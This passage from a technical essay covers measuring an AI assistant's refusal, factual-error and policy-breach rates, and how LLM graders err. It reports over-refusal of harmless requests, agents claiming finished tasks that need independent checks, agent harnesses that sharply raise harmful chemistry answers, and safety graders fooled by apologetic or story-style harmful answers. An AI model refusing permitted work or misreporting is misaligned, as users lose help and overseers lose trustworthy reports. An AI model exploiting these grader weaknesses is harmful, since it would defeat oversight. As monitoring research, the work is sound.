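Llama and DeepSeek fit the usual idea of a trade-off between caution and helpfulness. Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata badly on both. But the near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, which refuses far more than any other model. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates have a correlation of about −0.4, so the other models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to comply with fewer toxic ones. Even then, over-refusal accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in harmful compliance. The audit also compares different models at one time, while an alarm follows one service as it changes.

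*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) comes closer to that situation. The researchers kept the model fixed and changed the harness, meaning the instructions, tools and other software around it. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five scientific harnesses, and repeated each request three times. The results here are for direct prompting, in which they did not disguise the requests.

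GPT-6-Luna on its own refused 46.0% of the time and gave harmful answers 2.7% of the time. Inside a harness called DrugAgent, its refusals fell to 8.7% and its harmful answers to 1.3%. The decrease in harm is too small to mean much, since it is a drop from four answers to two out of 150. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer in three attempts stayed at 4%. An alarm for falling refusals would therefore have gone off without any increase in harm. Across all the set-ups, GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate ranged from 8.7% to 64.7%, while its rate of harmful answers never exceeded 2.7%.

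The same harness had a very different effect on GPT-5.2. Refusals fell from 98.7% to 18.7%, and harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 50.0%. An operator who saw only the drop in refusals could not have known which of the two cases it was dealing with.

Lee and colleagues point out that an answer can be harmless because it is incomplete or technically wrong. That may explain GPT-6-Luna's result, but they did not establish what its remaining answers contained. They found refusals by searching for keywords, which can miss unusual phrasing, and used GPT-5.5 to judge harm. They also argue, reasonably, that technical errors are not a lasting safeguard as models improve. For a monitoring plan, this means the operator must measure its own deployed system, because a rate the developer measured on the bare model may not apply to it.

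*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) followed four model families through a change of generation. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, half with images and half in text only. The researchers sent the same prompts to eight releases and collected 82,256 human ratings of the answers.

| Older and newer model | Successful attacks | Outright refusals |
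|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, then 27% | Far fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9%, then 19% | Far fewer |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62%, then 55% | Slightly fewer |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39%, then 34% | More |

In every family except Pixtral, refusals and harm moved in opposite directions, as they would if refusals were a good proxy for safety. The sizes of the changes support that proxy much less well. For prompts with images, Ford and colleagues estimate that the chance of an outright refusal fell from 83% for GPT-4o to 0.04% for GPT-5. Successful attacks on those prompts rose only from 9% to 27%, so most of the answers that replaced refusals must have been harmless.

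The attack rates come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives lower ones for some of the older models. The main text also attributes Claude's low harm scores to frequent refusals, but the appendix gives an estimated outright refusal rate of only about 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A panel of 17 people rated the older models and a panel of 12 rated the newer ones, which could explain part of the difference between generations.

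A model's refusals can also improve in one respect and worsen in another. Anthropic found that in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. Both changes raise the total refusal rate, but only the first is an improvement. Developers sometimes knowingly accept over-refusal, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1 when it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity. It expects the model's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses. An over-refusal objective therefore has to allow some refusals of harmless requests, just as an uptime objective allows some errors.

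### Claims, answers and "I don't know"

A factual error rate can be the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a false claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both rates for four of the company's models. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For its successor, gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The error rate therefore fell by 65% on the first measure and 78% on the second.

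Neither measure can be calculated from the other. The average o3 response contained 7.7 correct claims, so it must have contained about nine in all. If errors occurred independently, roughly 70% of responses would have at least one. The reported figure is much lower, presumably because it covers only major errors and because errors tend to occur together.

The claim rate is also a weak target, because a model can lower it by padding each answer with easy, true statements, without correcting any mistakes. Counting answers that contain a major error removes that incentive, but it treats an answer with one such error the same as an answer with ten. For most users, counting answers is probably closer to what matters, which is whether they can rely on the answer they got.

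A model may also decline to answer a question because it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* distinguishes accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and argues that errors are worse than abstentions. If a test counts only correct answers, a model that guesses will look better than one that admits uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time and the older o4-mini 1% of the time.

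An error rate therefore depends on what happens to the abstentions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of one model on SimpleQA. The August version got 46% of the questions right and 49% wrong, which leaves 5% unanswered. The October version got 44% right and 52% wrong. The same results produce quite different error rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | August | October |
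|---|---|---|
| All questions | 49% | 52% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 52% | 54% |
| Questions it did not get right | 91% | 93% |

OpenAI uses the first definition here. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* uses the third for its own test, AA-Omniscience, to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. This is useful to know, but the rate can rise even when the model improves. If an update to the August version raised correct answers to 60%, cut wrong ones to 38% and left 2% unanswered, the error rate by the third definition would rise from 91% to 95%.

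A model can also score very well by this definition without being very useful. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 67%. For the assistant, the simplest solution is to measure wrong answers as a share of all factual questions and count abstentions separately, so that nobody can improve one figure at the expense of the other without it being noticed.

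Live traffic does not come with reference answers to grade against. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model with web access look for factual errors in the responses. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on how well the grader searches and what is on the web at the time. The operator also has to decide whether to count poems, role play and other conversations in which truth is not at issue. Including them in the denominator lowers the error rate, and it falls further if they become a larger share of traffic.

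### Policies that change

Policy compliance seems the easiest of the three to define because the rules are already in writing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* reports a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks that the model produced no output that the relevant OpenAI policy disallows. A refusal always passes this check. But if a service's rules also require it to help with legitimate requests, over-refusal also breaches policy, and the operator has to decide whether to count it.

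OpenAI measures this on examples built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It introduced them because scores on its older tests had become too high to show further progress, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A developer needs difficult examples to improve a model, but a customer who copied the resulting percentage into a contract would be setting a limit for a kind of traffic that rarely occurs. Scores from before and after a test is replaced are also not comparable.

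The rules also change. Suppose the assistant breaches its policy in 60 conversations a day, and the operator then forbids it to recommend doses of prescription drugs, which it has been doing in another 80. The count rises overnight to 140, although the model is answering exactly as it did before. That is a burn rate of 1.4, which will use up the monthly budget in about three weeks.

The operator can deal with this by recording the policy version with every grade and applying both versions to the same conversations for a few weeks. The counts under the old version show whether the model has changed, and the gap between the two counts is the effect of the new rule. The version also matters in a contract, because a provider that can rewrite the policy on its own can meet a target it had been missing by permitting what the model already does.

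For the assistant, a workable set of definitions might be:

| Rate | Bad event | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | The assistant declines a request that the policy allows | Conversations with an allowed request |
| Harmful compliance | It fulfils a request that the policy forbids | Conversations with a forbidden request |
| Factual error | It makes at least one major false statement | Conversations with a factual question |
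| Policy breach | It breaks any written rule | All conversations |

Other definitions would be just as defensible. These, for instance, count a rude remark and instructions for making a weapon as one breach each, although the instructions are far more serious.

### When the requests change and the model does not

Even a carefully defined rate can move because users have changed. Suppose the assistant refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 40% of sensitive ones, such as questions about drugs or weapons, and that sensitive requests make up 5% of traffic. This proportion is the case mix. The overall refusal rate is

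0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%.

Now a drug scandal is in the news, and the sensitive share rises to 8%. The model refuses each kind of request at the same rate as before, but the overall refusal rate rises to 4.12%. With one request per conversation, that is 1,170 more refusals a day, and an alarm set at 3.5% would go off.

Suppose instead that the share rises to 8% and, in the same week, an update makes the model refuse only 25% of sensitive requests. The overall rate is then 2.92%, almost unchanged, so the alarm does not go off. But the model now answers 1,200 sensitive requests a day that it would have refused before the update, and some of these may be harmful.

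Operators can guard against this by reporting each stratum, or kind of request, separately. In the second case, the figure for sensitive requests falls from 40% to 25%, which nobody could miss. They can also reweight the results to a fixed mix by multiplying the current rate in each stratum by that stratum's original share of traffic and adding up the products. With the original 95% and 5%, the three situations look like this:

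| Situation | Sensitive share | Sensitive requests refused | Overall rate | Rate at the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 40% | 2.95% | 2.95% |
| More sensitive requests | 8% | 40% | 4.12% | 2.95% |
| More sensitive requests and a changed model | 8% | 25% | 2.92% | 2.20% |

The reweighted rate changes only when the model does, even if the mix of users shifts. Al Hasan and Biswas make the same adjustment when they compare refusals across demographic groups, because some groups appear more often in a benchmark's toxic prompts. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, whichever group the prompt mentions. The adjustment changed refusal rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

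The separate figures are still needed after reweighting, because opposite changes can cancel out. If the refusal rate had risen from 1% to 1.8% for ordinary requests and fallen to 25% for sensitive ones, the reweighted rate would be 2.96%, which would hide both changes. Similarly, in Ford and colleagues' study, the overall rate of successful attacks rose from 19% to 27% between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but this combines a large rise for prompts with images and a fall from 30% to 26% for prompts without them.

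Reweighting also doesn't correct for changes within a stratum. If people who used to ask about drug interactions start asking how to make the drugs, the model should refuse more of the sensitive requests, and the reweighted refusal rate will rise even though the model is behaving correctly. Finer strata reduce this problem but leave fewer conversations in each. The operator also needs a way to sort requests into strata, usually another model, and a change in that model can look like a change in traffic.

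The unadjusted rate is still worth keeping because it describes what users experienced and the policy breach objective depends on it. If forbidden requests to the assistant tripled from 500 to 1,500 a day and it kept fulfilling 10% of them, it would breach policy 150 times a day and exceed its limit. The operator would have to respond even though the model had not become worse. A contract should specify whether the provider or the customer bears the risk of such a change in traffic.

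### AgentSLA and the service boundary

*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a language for writing agreements about AI agents in a form that software can process. An agreement consists of guarantee terms, each of which specifies the agent it covers, any preconditions and one or more objectives. An objective compares a metric with a value. In the paper's example, the average time to the first token over the last ten messages must be under one second.

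The language adds two features for AI agents. Every metric has a field for uncertainty, because a model may give different answers to the same input. A drift metric subtracts a quantity's average over one time window from its average over the next, so an agreement can limit how fast the quantity changes.

The built-in metrics include accuracy, tests for several kinds of bias, response time, energy use and output length, but not refusals, false claims or policy breaches. Users cannot add their own metrics, although Jouneaux and Cabot plan to allow it. An operator could write a grading rule in a metric's free-text description, but would still have to choose the metric's type from the built-in list.

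The language also has no rule for applying the uncertainty. Suppose the assistant's measured breach rate is 0.09%, with an uncertainty of 0.03 percentage points, and the limit is 0.1%. The provider will say that it has met the objective, a cautious customer will reply that the true rate could be 0.12%, and the agreement supports both readings. Measuring drift between neighbouring windows can also miss a slow decline. If the breach rate rose by 0.01 percentage points a week, it would go from 0.05% to 0.15% in ten weeks without exceeding a weekly drift limit of 0.02 points.

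Chraiti and Saimler (2026), in *AI Sessions for Network-Exposed AI-as-a-Service*, are much stricter about what belongs in a contract. They design agreements for AI services that a telecom network would provide, and they require every objective to be "falsifiable at the service boundary", the point where the customer's system meets the provider's. Their list contains the time to the first response, two limits on slow responses, a minimum probability of completion, a timeout and a minimum output rate, all of which a quick refusal could meet.

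Their contract does protect the customer against some hidden changes. It fixes the model version and lists the only substitutes the provider may use. Otherwise, the provider could switch models without the customer knowing, and the measurements would no longer describe one system. This resembles the fixed snapshot in OpenAI's Scale Tier.

The boundary rule is attractive because it avoids disputes that neither side can settle. But the main obstacle to including refusals and false statements is that the two sides have no agreed way of deciding whether an answer is good. The location of the measurement matters less, since the customer receives the full text of every answer and can examine it as easily as the provider can. If a contract named the policy version, the grader and the conversations to be graded, either side could repeat the test, and a behavioural objective would come fairly close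 to meeting Chraiti and Saimler's requirement.

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that such contracts should cover more than the usual limits on availability, speed and errors. They should also specify how much uncertainty the parties will tolerate and how to measure validation coverage, presumably the share of the agent's work that somebody has checked. That seems right, but the paper lists what contracts need without supplying the definitions.

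Research on payment often assumes that this step has been done. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) work out how a customer who may leave at any time can pay a provider so that it has no reason to substitute a cheaper model. They assume a function that assigns a quality signal to every prompt and response. Such a function exists for a programming task with automatic tests, but constructing one is most of the work of measuring policy breaches.

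Software can detect some false statements. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, study agents that copy or delete files and then report that they have finished. Before the task starts, an operator writes down a condition that software can check, such as the right number of bytes at the destination within 30 seconds. A separate program checks the condition every three seconds, and the agent's report doesn't count as evidence. Similarly, if the assistant told a customer that it had cancelled an order, its operator could check the claim against the order database. As Orzechowski and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee covers only what the condition specifies. A copy with the right number of bytes but corrupted contents would pass unless the condition also included a checksum.

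Their program can return "Fulfilled", "Violated" or "NotDetermined", the last for cases without enough readable evidence to decide. Graders of conversations also need an undecided verdict, and the agreement has to say how to count it. If graders could not decide about 2% of the assistant's conversations, there would be 2,000 undecided cases a day against an allowance of 100 breaches. The monthly error budget would run out in a day and a half if these all counted as breaches, and up to twenty times the permitted number of breaches could go unrecorded if none did.

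## Errors made by the graders

Graders sometimes give wrong verdicts, which, unlike undecided ones, can't be told apart from correct verdicts in the count. The assistant's grader would normally be a language model, since no team could read 100,000 conversations a day. The objective allows one breach in 1,000 conversations, so even a grader that is right 99% of the time would make about ten mistakes for every breach the objective allows.

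### False flags outnumber real breaches

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They describe the test by two numbers, which also work for a grader. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad responses that the grader marks bad, and specificity is the share of truly good responses that it marks good. If p is the true breach rate, the flags consist of the breaches the grader catches and the good conversations it flags by mistake:

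observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose the assistant's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the assistant is exactly at its limit. Of the day's 100,000 conversations, 100 contain a breach, and the grader catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 conversations. The observed breach rate is therefore 1.089%, and only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are real breaches. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for this share, which is called the positive predictive value.

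If the operator fed these flags into the burn-rate alarms, the burn rate would stay close to 11 even while the service was meeting its objective. The six-hour rule, which pages an engineer at 6, would fire constantly, and the monthly budget would appear to run out in less than three days. An assistant that never breached policy would still show a burn rate of 10. The one-hour rule, with its threshold of 14.4, would not fire until the true breach rate reached 0.49%, nearly five times the limit.

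| Situation | Real breaches a day | Flags a day | Observed rate | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 100 | 1,089 | 1.089% | 8.3% |
| Breaches double | 200 | 1,178 | 1.178% | 15.3% |
| Specificity falls to 98.9% | 100 | 1,189 | 1.189% | 7.6% |

A doubling of real breaches adds 89 flags a day. A fall of a tenth of a percentage point in the grader's specificity adds 100, even if the assistant's behaviour is unchanged. Either change would show up within days, because a count of about 1,100 typically varies by only 33 or so from day to day by chance. The main difficulty is that the operator cannot tell from the count alone which change has happened.

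### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the operator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the observed rate. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains its properties. For the assistant, the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ 0.89 = 0.1%, and 0.2% after the doubling.

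*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected grades overstate the rate of a bad event when it is low and understate it when it is high. The assistant's grader would overstate breach rates below about 9% and understate those above it.

A small error in the assumed specificity can badly distort the corrected breach rate. If specificity has fallen to 98.9% and the operator still uses 99%, the formula gives 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the operator assumes 98.9% and the true value is 99%, it gives −0.01%. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result like this means the assumed values do not fit the data, but an error in the other direction gives no such warning because the result is plausible. Sensitivity matters much less when breaches are rare. If it were really 80% and the operator assumed 90%, the corrected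 rate would be 0.089%, which is close enough for most purposes.

An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much uncertainty the correction can add. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had checked the test on 32 people without HIV and found one false positive. The correction cut the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and about four fifths of the variance came from the small validation study. The assistant's operator would need to test the grader on far more than 32 good conversations. Even if people had confirmed 1,000 conversations as good and the grader had flagged ten of them, the 95% interval would extend about 0.7 percentage points either side of the corrected rate, which is seven times the limit.

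### What agreement figures leave out

Published studies of model graders mostly report agreement with people and seldom report specificity on ordinary traffic. Agreement is measured on scales such as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several recent safety graders do well on this measure. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model graders reached a kappa of 0.74 with human annotators on whether a final answer was unsafe, at least as high as the annotators' agreement with each other. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), GPT-4o and clinicians rated chatbot conversations about suicide risk. Agreement was 0.76 among all the raters and 0.77 among the clinicians alone.

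Agreement depends on what the grader is assessing. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tested replies to users with delusions, found agreement of 0.74 to 0.86 on measures of safety but only 0.17 to 0.57 on empathy. Grading is therefore likely to be much less reliable for an operator's rule requiring a "supportive tone" than for a ban on describing suicide methods.

These figures are still little help in judging a limit of 0.1%. The *Chain of Risk* sample was a balanced set of 80 examples. If 40 of them were safe and a grader got all 40 right, its specificity could still be as low as about 93%. Kappa also depends on how common breaches are in the sample. On a sample that is half breaches, the assistant's grader would have a kappa of 0.89, which most researchers would call excellent. In live traffic, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would be 0.15. It would agree with people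 on 99% of conversations, but a program that passed every conversation would agree with them on 99.9%.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six model graders kept to their verdicts when the questions and answers were translated into five more languages. The graders judged GPT-4o-mini's answers to 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as financial advice, and 56 about more obvious harms, such as violence. On regulated advice, a grader called Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict. Across the graders, corrected agreement on safety ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for the obvious harms and from 0.09 to 0.58 for regulated advice, leaving out one grader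 that gave the same verdict every time.

The graders disagreed partly over what the rules should allow. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other graders were far more permissive. Without a written policy, neither view can be called a mistake. Under a policy that allows general financial information, Haiku's reading would produce a huge number of false flags, so the operator has to give the grader the actual policy and check that the grader follows it.

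Factual errors can be harder to grade than overt harm. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models grade answers to MMLU-Pro, a test whose correct answers are known, and calculated each model's sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction. Random guessing scores 0, and the assistant's hypothetical grader scores 0.89. Fiedler's graders scored between 0.40 and 0.67 on mathematics and between 0.09 and 0.53 on biology. At 0.09, the correction multiplies every error in its inputs by about eleven. The better grader, Gemma 4 31B, is small by current standards. A stronger model with web access would presumably do better, but an operator has to measure this before relying on it.

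### Apologies, stories and Japanese

Some graders' safety verdicts depend on how an answer sounds. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models on pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. Any harmful content remained in both, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless judged the apologetic copy safer, with a net preference of 97 percentage points. Command R preferred the copy without the apology, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. In a more realistic task, where the graders compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points.

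These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the test asks for comparisons, whereas the assistant's grader would judge one conversation at a time. But the weakness also appears when graders judge single answers. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote answers in different styles and had people label them again, and the labels barely changed. When the answers were in a storytelling style, three safety graders missed more of the harmful ones, and the share missed by the worst affected rose by 24 percentage points. A fourth grader instead flagged more harmless answers, and its false flag rate rose by 6 points. If the assistant's answers became more like stories, a rise of that size would mean about 6,000 more false flags a day.

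Panels of several graders help only partly, because graders with the same weakness make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, requiring two graders to both flag a conversation would reduce false flags from 1% to 0.01%, while sensitivity would fall only to 81%. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that apologies still influenced even their best panels. In a study of replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, a single grader did slightly better than a panel (*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, 2026).

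Several governments' AI safety institutes tested a model grader in ten languages, with people in each country checking its verdicts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the grader and the people disagreed on 18.9% of verdicts in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. The rate was 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and this was the most common reason for disagreement. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the differences may come from the annotators rather than the grader.

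Other studies disagree about how much language affects graders' reliability. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that graders were inconsistent across languages and worst in those with little training data, and that larger models were no better. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured nearly equal agreement in English, Korean and Chinese, but with one annotator and about 100 comparisons per language. It also measured agreement on general quality, not safety. For South Asian languages, *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual reviewers. The safest course is to include at least some human evaluation in every language, as the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends.

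When a grader's accuracy differs by language, a change in the mix of languages also changes its overall error rate. Suppose specificity is 97% in Japanese and 99% in English, and Japanese conversations grow by five percentage points of traffic at the expense of English. The grader will flag another 100 good conversations a day, as many as in the last row of the table above.

### Experts who disagree, and criteria that shift

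Sensitivity and specificity compare the grader's judgments with the truth, which in practice means the judgments of human reviewers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how well such reviewers agree. Three certified psychiatrists used the same eight-factor rubric to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 usually considered the minimum acceptable. They agreed least about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

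More careful rating would probably not have resolved the psychiatrists' disagreement. Their scores differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each explained a coherent approach. One prioritized safety, another keeping the patient engaged, and the third cultural context. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them holds. In a contract dispute, a provider and a customer could each find a qualified expert to support them.

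Clinicians can agree much better than this. Those using the rubric in *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, had an agreement score of 0.77, although the two studies use different statistics and tasks, so the size of the gap is approximate. *VERA-MH* had narrowed the rubric's questions and put them in a fixed order, and reports that this helped model graders agree with clinicians. It may well help clinicians agree with each other too, since two psychiatrists can agree that a reply named a method of suicide and still disagree about whether the reply was appropriate. An operator could try to get more consistent labels in the same way, but would miss anything the narrow questions do not cover.

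Human graders also make mistakes. A grader who wrongly marked one good conversation in 500 as a breach would report a breach rate of 0.3% for a service whose true rate was 0.1%. When breaches are this rare, a second person should check every breach the first reports.

Graders' standards can also change while they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift" and describes developers who revised their criteria as they graded, because seeing the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed the same in subject experts, and asks whether they were discovering what mattered or merely reacting to the examples in front of them. Some designers now treat the drift as normal. For example, the scoring tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) helps people derive their criteria from the examples.

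Changing the criteria while grading is sensible when somebody is writing a rubric, but it causes trouble in monitoring. If reviewers pass borderline medical answers in the first week and count them as breaches by the fourth, the measured breach rate rises even though the model, the written policy and the grading software have not changed. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares this to teachers who adjust a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays and then have to go back to the first ones. To check for this drift, an operator could mix some of last month's conversations into this month's batch and see whether they get the same labels.

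### Graders get updates too

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may update or retire a model without notice, so users who want to continue using a model as a grader must keep revalidating it. An operator that runs an open-weight grader on its own machines avoids unannounced changes, but will eventually want to replace it with a better one.

A new version of a grading model can be stricter or more lenient than the one before it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions that graded school essays. The severity of the marks changed in all five pairs, but in no consistent direction. Agreement with the human marks rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

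Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that average scores can hide the worst kind of change. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and the new Gemma may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal and could still list more defects in the flawed ones, but its scores no longer reflected these differences. The same version worked normally on code reviews.

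Zhang and Yang recommend running about 200 test gradings, on examples from the operator's own field, before switching to a new grader. If the new grader cannot distinguish good examples from bad, the operator should not use it. If it ranks the examples differently from the old grader, the operator needs to regrade old results, because no formula can convert the old scores to match the new ranking. Simple recalibration works only if the new grader's scores all differ from the old ones by the same amount.

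That protects against planned changes. For unannounced ones, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled examples and having the current grader score them repeatedly alongside the live traffic. Because the examples stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the grader. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of 1,200 items, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed examples and one regrading for every five live items, the method caught the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 examples and a quarter as many regradings, it caught the switch in only four of 60 runs on each task.

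If the grader and the product change at about the same time, the method is designed to attribute the change to the grader, so a real decline in the product goes unaddressed until somebody has dealt with the grader. The method also detects only fairly large changes in the grader. On 200 good conversations, a grader with 99% specificity makes two mistakes on average, and one with 98.9% makes 2.2. That difference is too small to detect, but it is enough to outweigh a doubling of the assistant's breaches.

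### Combining many model grades with a few human ones

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the grader. Prediction-powered inference uses them to estimate the rate itself, with the grader in a supporting role. People label a small random sample, and the grader grades both that sample and all the other traffic. In its tunable form, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, the estimate amounts to

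human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in other traffic − grader's rate in the sample),

where λ sets how much weight the grader gets.

For example, people check 1,000 answers for factual errors and find them in 5.0%. The grader flags 6.0% of the same answers but 6.8% of the rest of the traffic, so the sample was apparently a little better than the traffic as a whole. The estimate adds λ times this 0.8-point difference to the human figure, which gives 5.8% with λ at 1 and 5.4% with λ at 0.5. A grader that is too strict inflates both of its rates, so its bias cancels in the difference, and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. With the best λ, it is also at least as precise as the human labels alone.

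The labelling saved depends on how closely the grades correlate with the true labels. With the assistant's grader and a true error rate of 5%, an operator using the best λ could reach the same precision with 73% fewer human labels. At a breach rate of 0.1%, the same grader would save 7%, because most of its flags would be false. The best λ would then be only about 0.08, making the result little more than the human count. Raising the grader's specificity to 99.99% would increase the saving to about 80%.

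The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when it is better to use a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a grader than to count the bad cases those labels identify. By their formula, calibrating the assistant's grader on a random sample would give an estimate with about 13 times the variance of the simple count. They tested seven model graders on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was good enough to make calibration the better choice. One of them was good enough on an easier benchmark.

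Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). An operator that sends reviewers where problems seem to be appearing breaks this assumption and needs one of the newer versions that allow earlier results to guide labelling.

### Calibrating on the old model

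The main objection to all of this is that the human labels describe the model as it was when the grader was calibrated. If the model then changes and the number of flags rises, the operator needs the calibration to interpret the rise, but can trust it less than before. Epidemiologists also assume that a test's error rates stay constant when they correct results week after week. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, notes that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is unbiased "under constant test characteristics". That assumption may be reasonably close to true for a laboratory virus test, but it fails for a grader that reacts to apologies if an update makes the model apologise less.

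Suppose an update doubles the assistant's breaches but doesn't change the style of its answers, so the grader's error rates stay the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the right rate, 0.2%, with the old calibration. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels and a λ of 0.08 gives 0.107%, missing the doubling almost completely, because it relies on a human count from before the update. If the update also changes the style, neither method is reliable.

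Fiedler shows that correcting grades with a calibration shared between models can increase the error. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades put it about 12 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one calibration for both models put Gemma 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the grader, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. This happened because both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety graders with 6,642 human labels and also found that they lose accuracy on other models' outputs, although its sample contained only outputs that another grader had already flagged as harmful.

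Two models from different companies probably differ more than two versions of one product, so these results may overstate the danger of a routine update. But the assistant's limit is so strict that a shift of a tenth of a point in specificity is enough to create a false doubling or hide a real one. Assuming that the new answers are similar to the old ones is not enough to rule out a shift that small.

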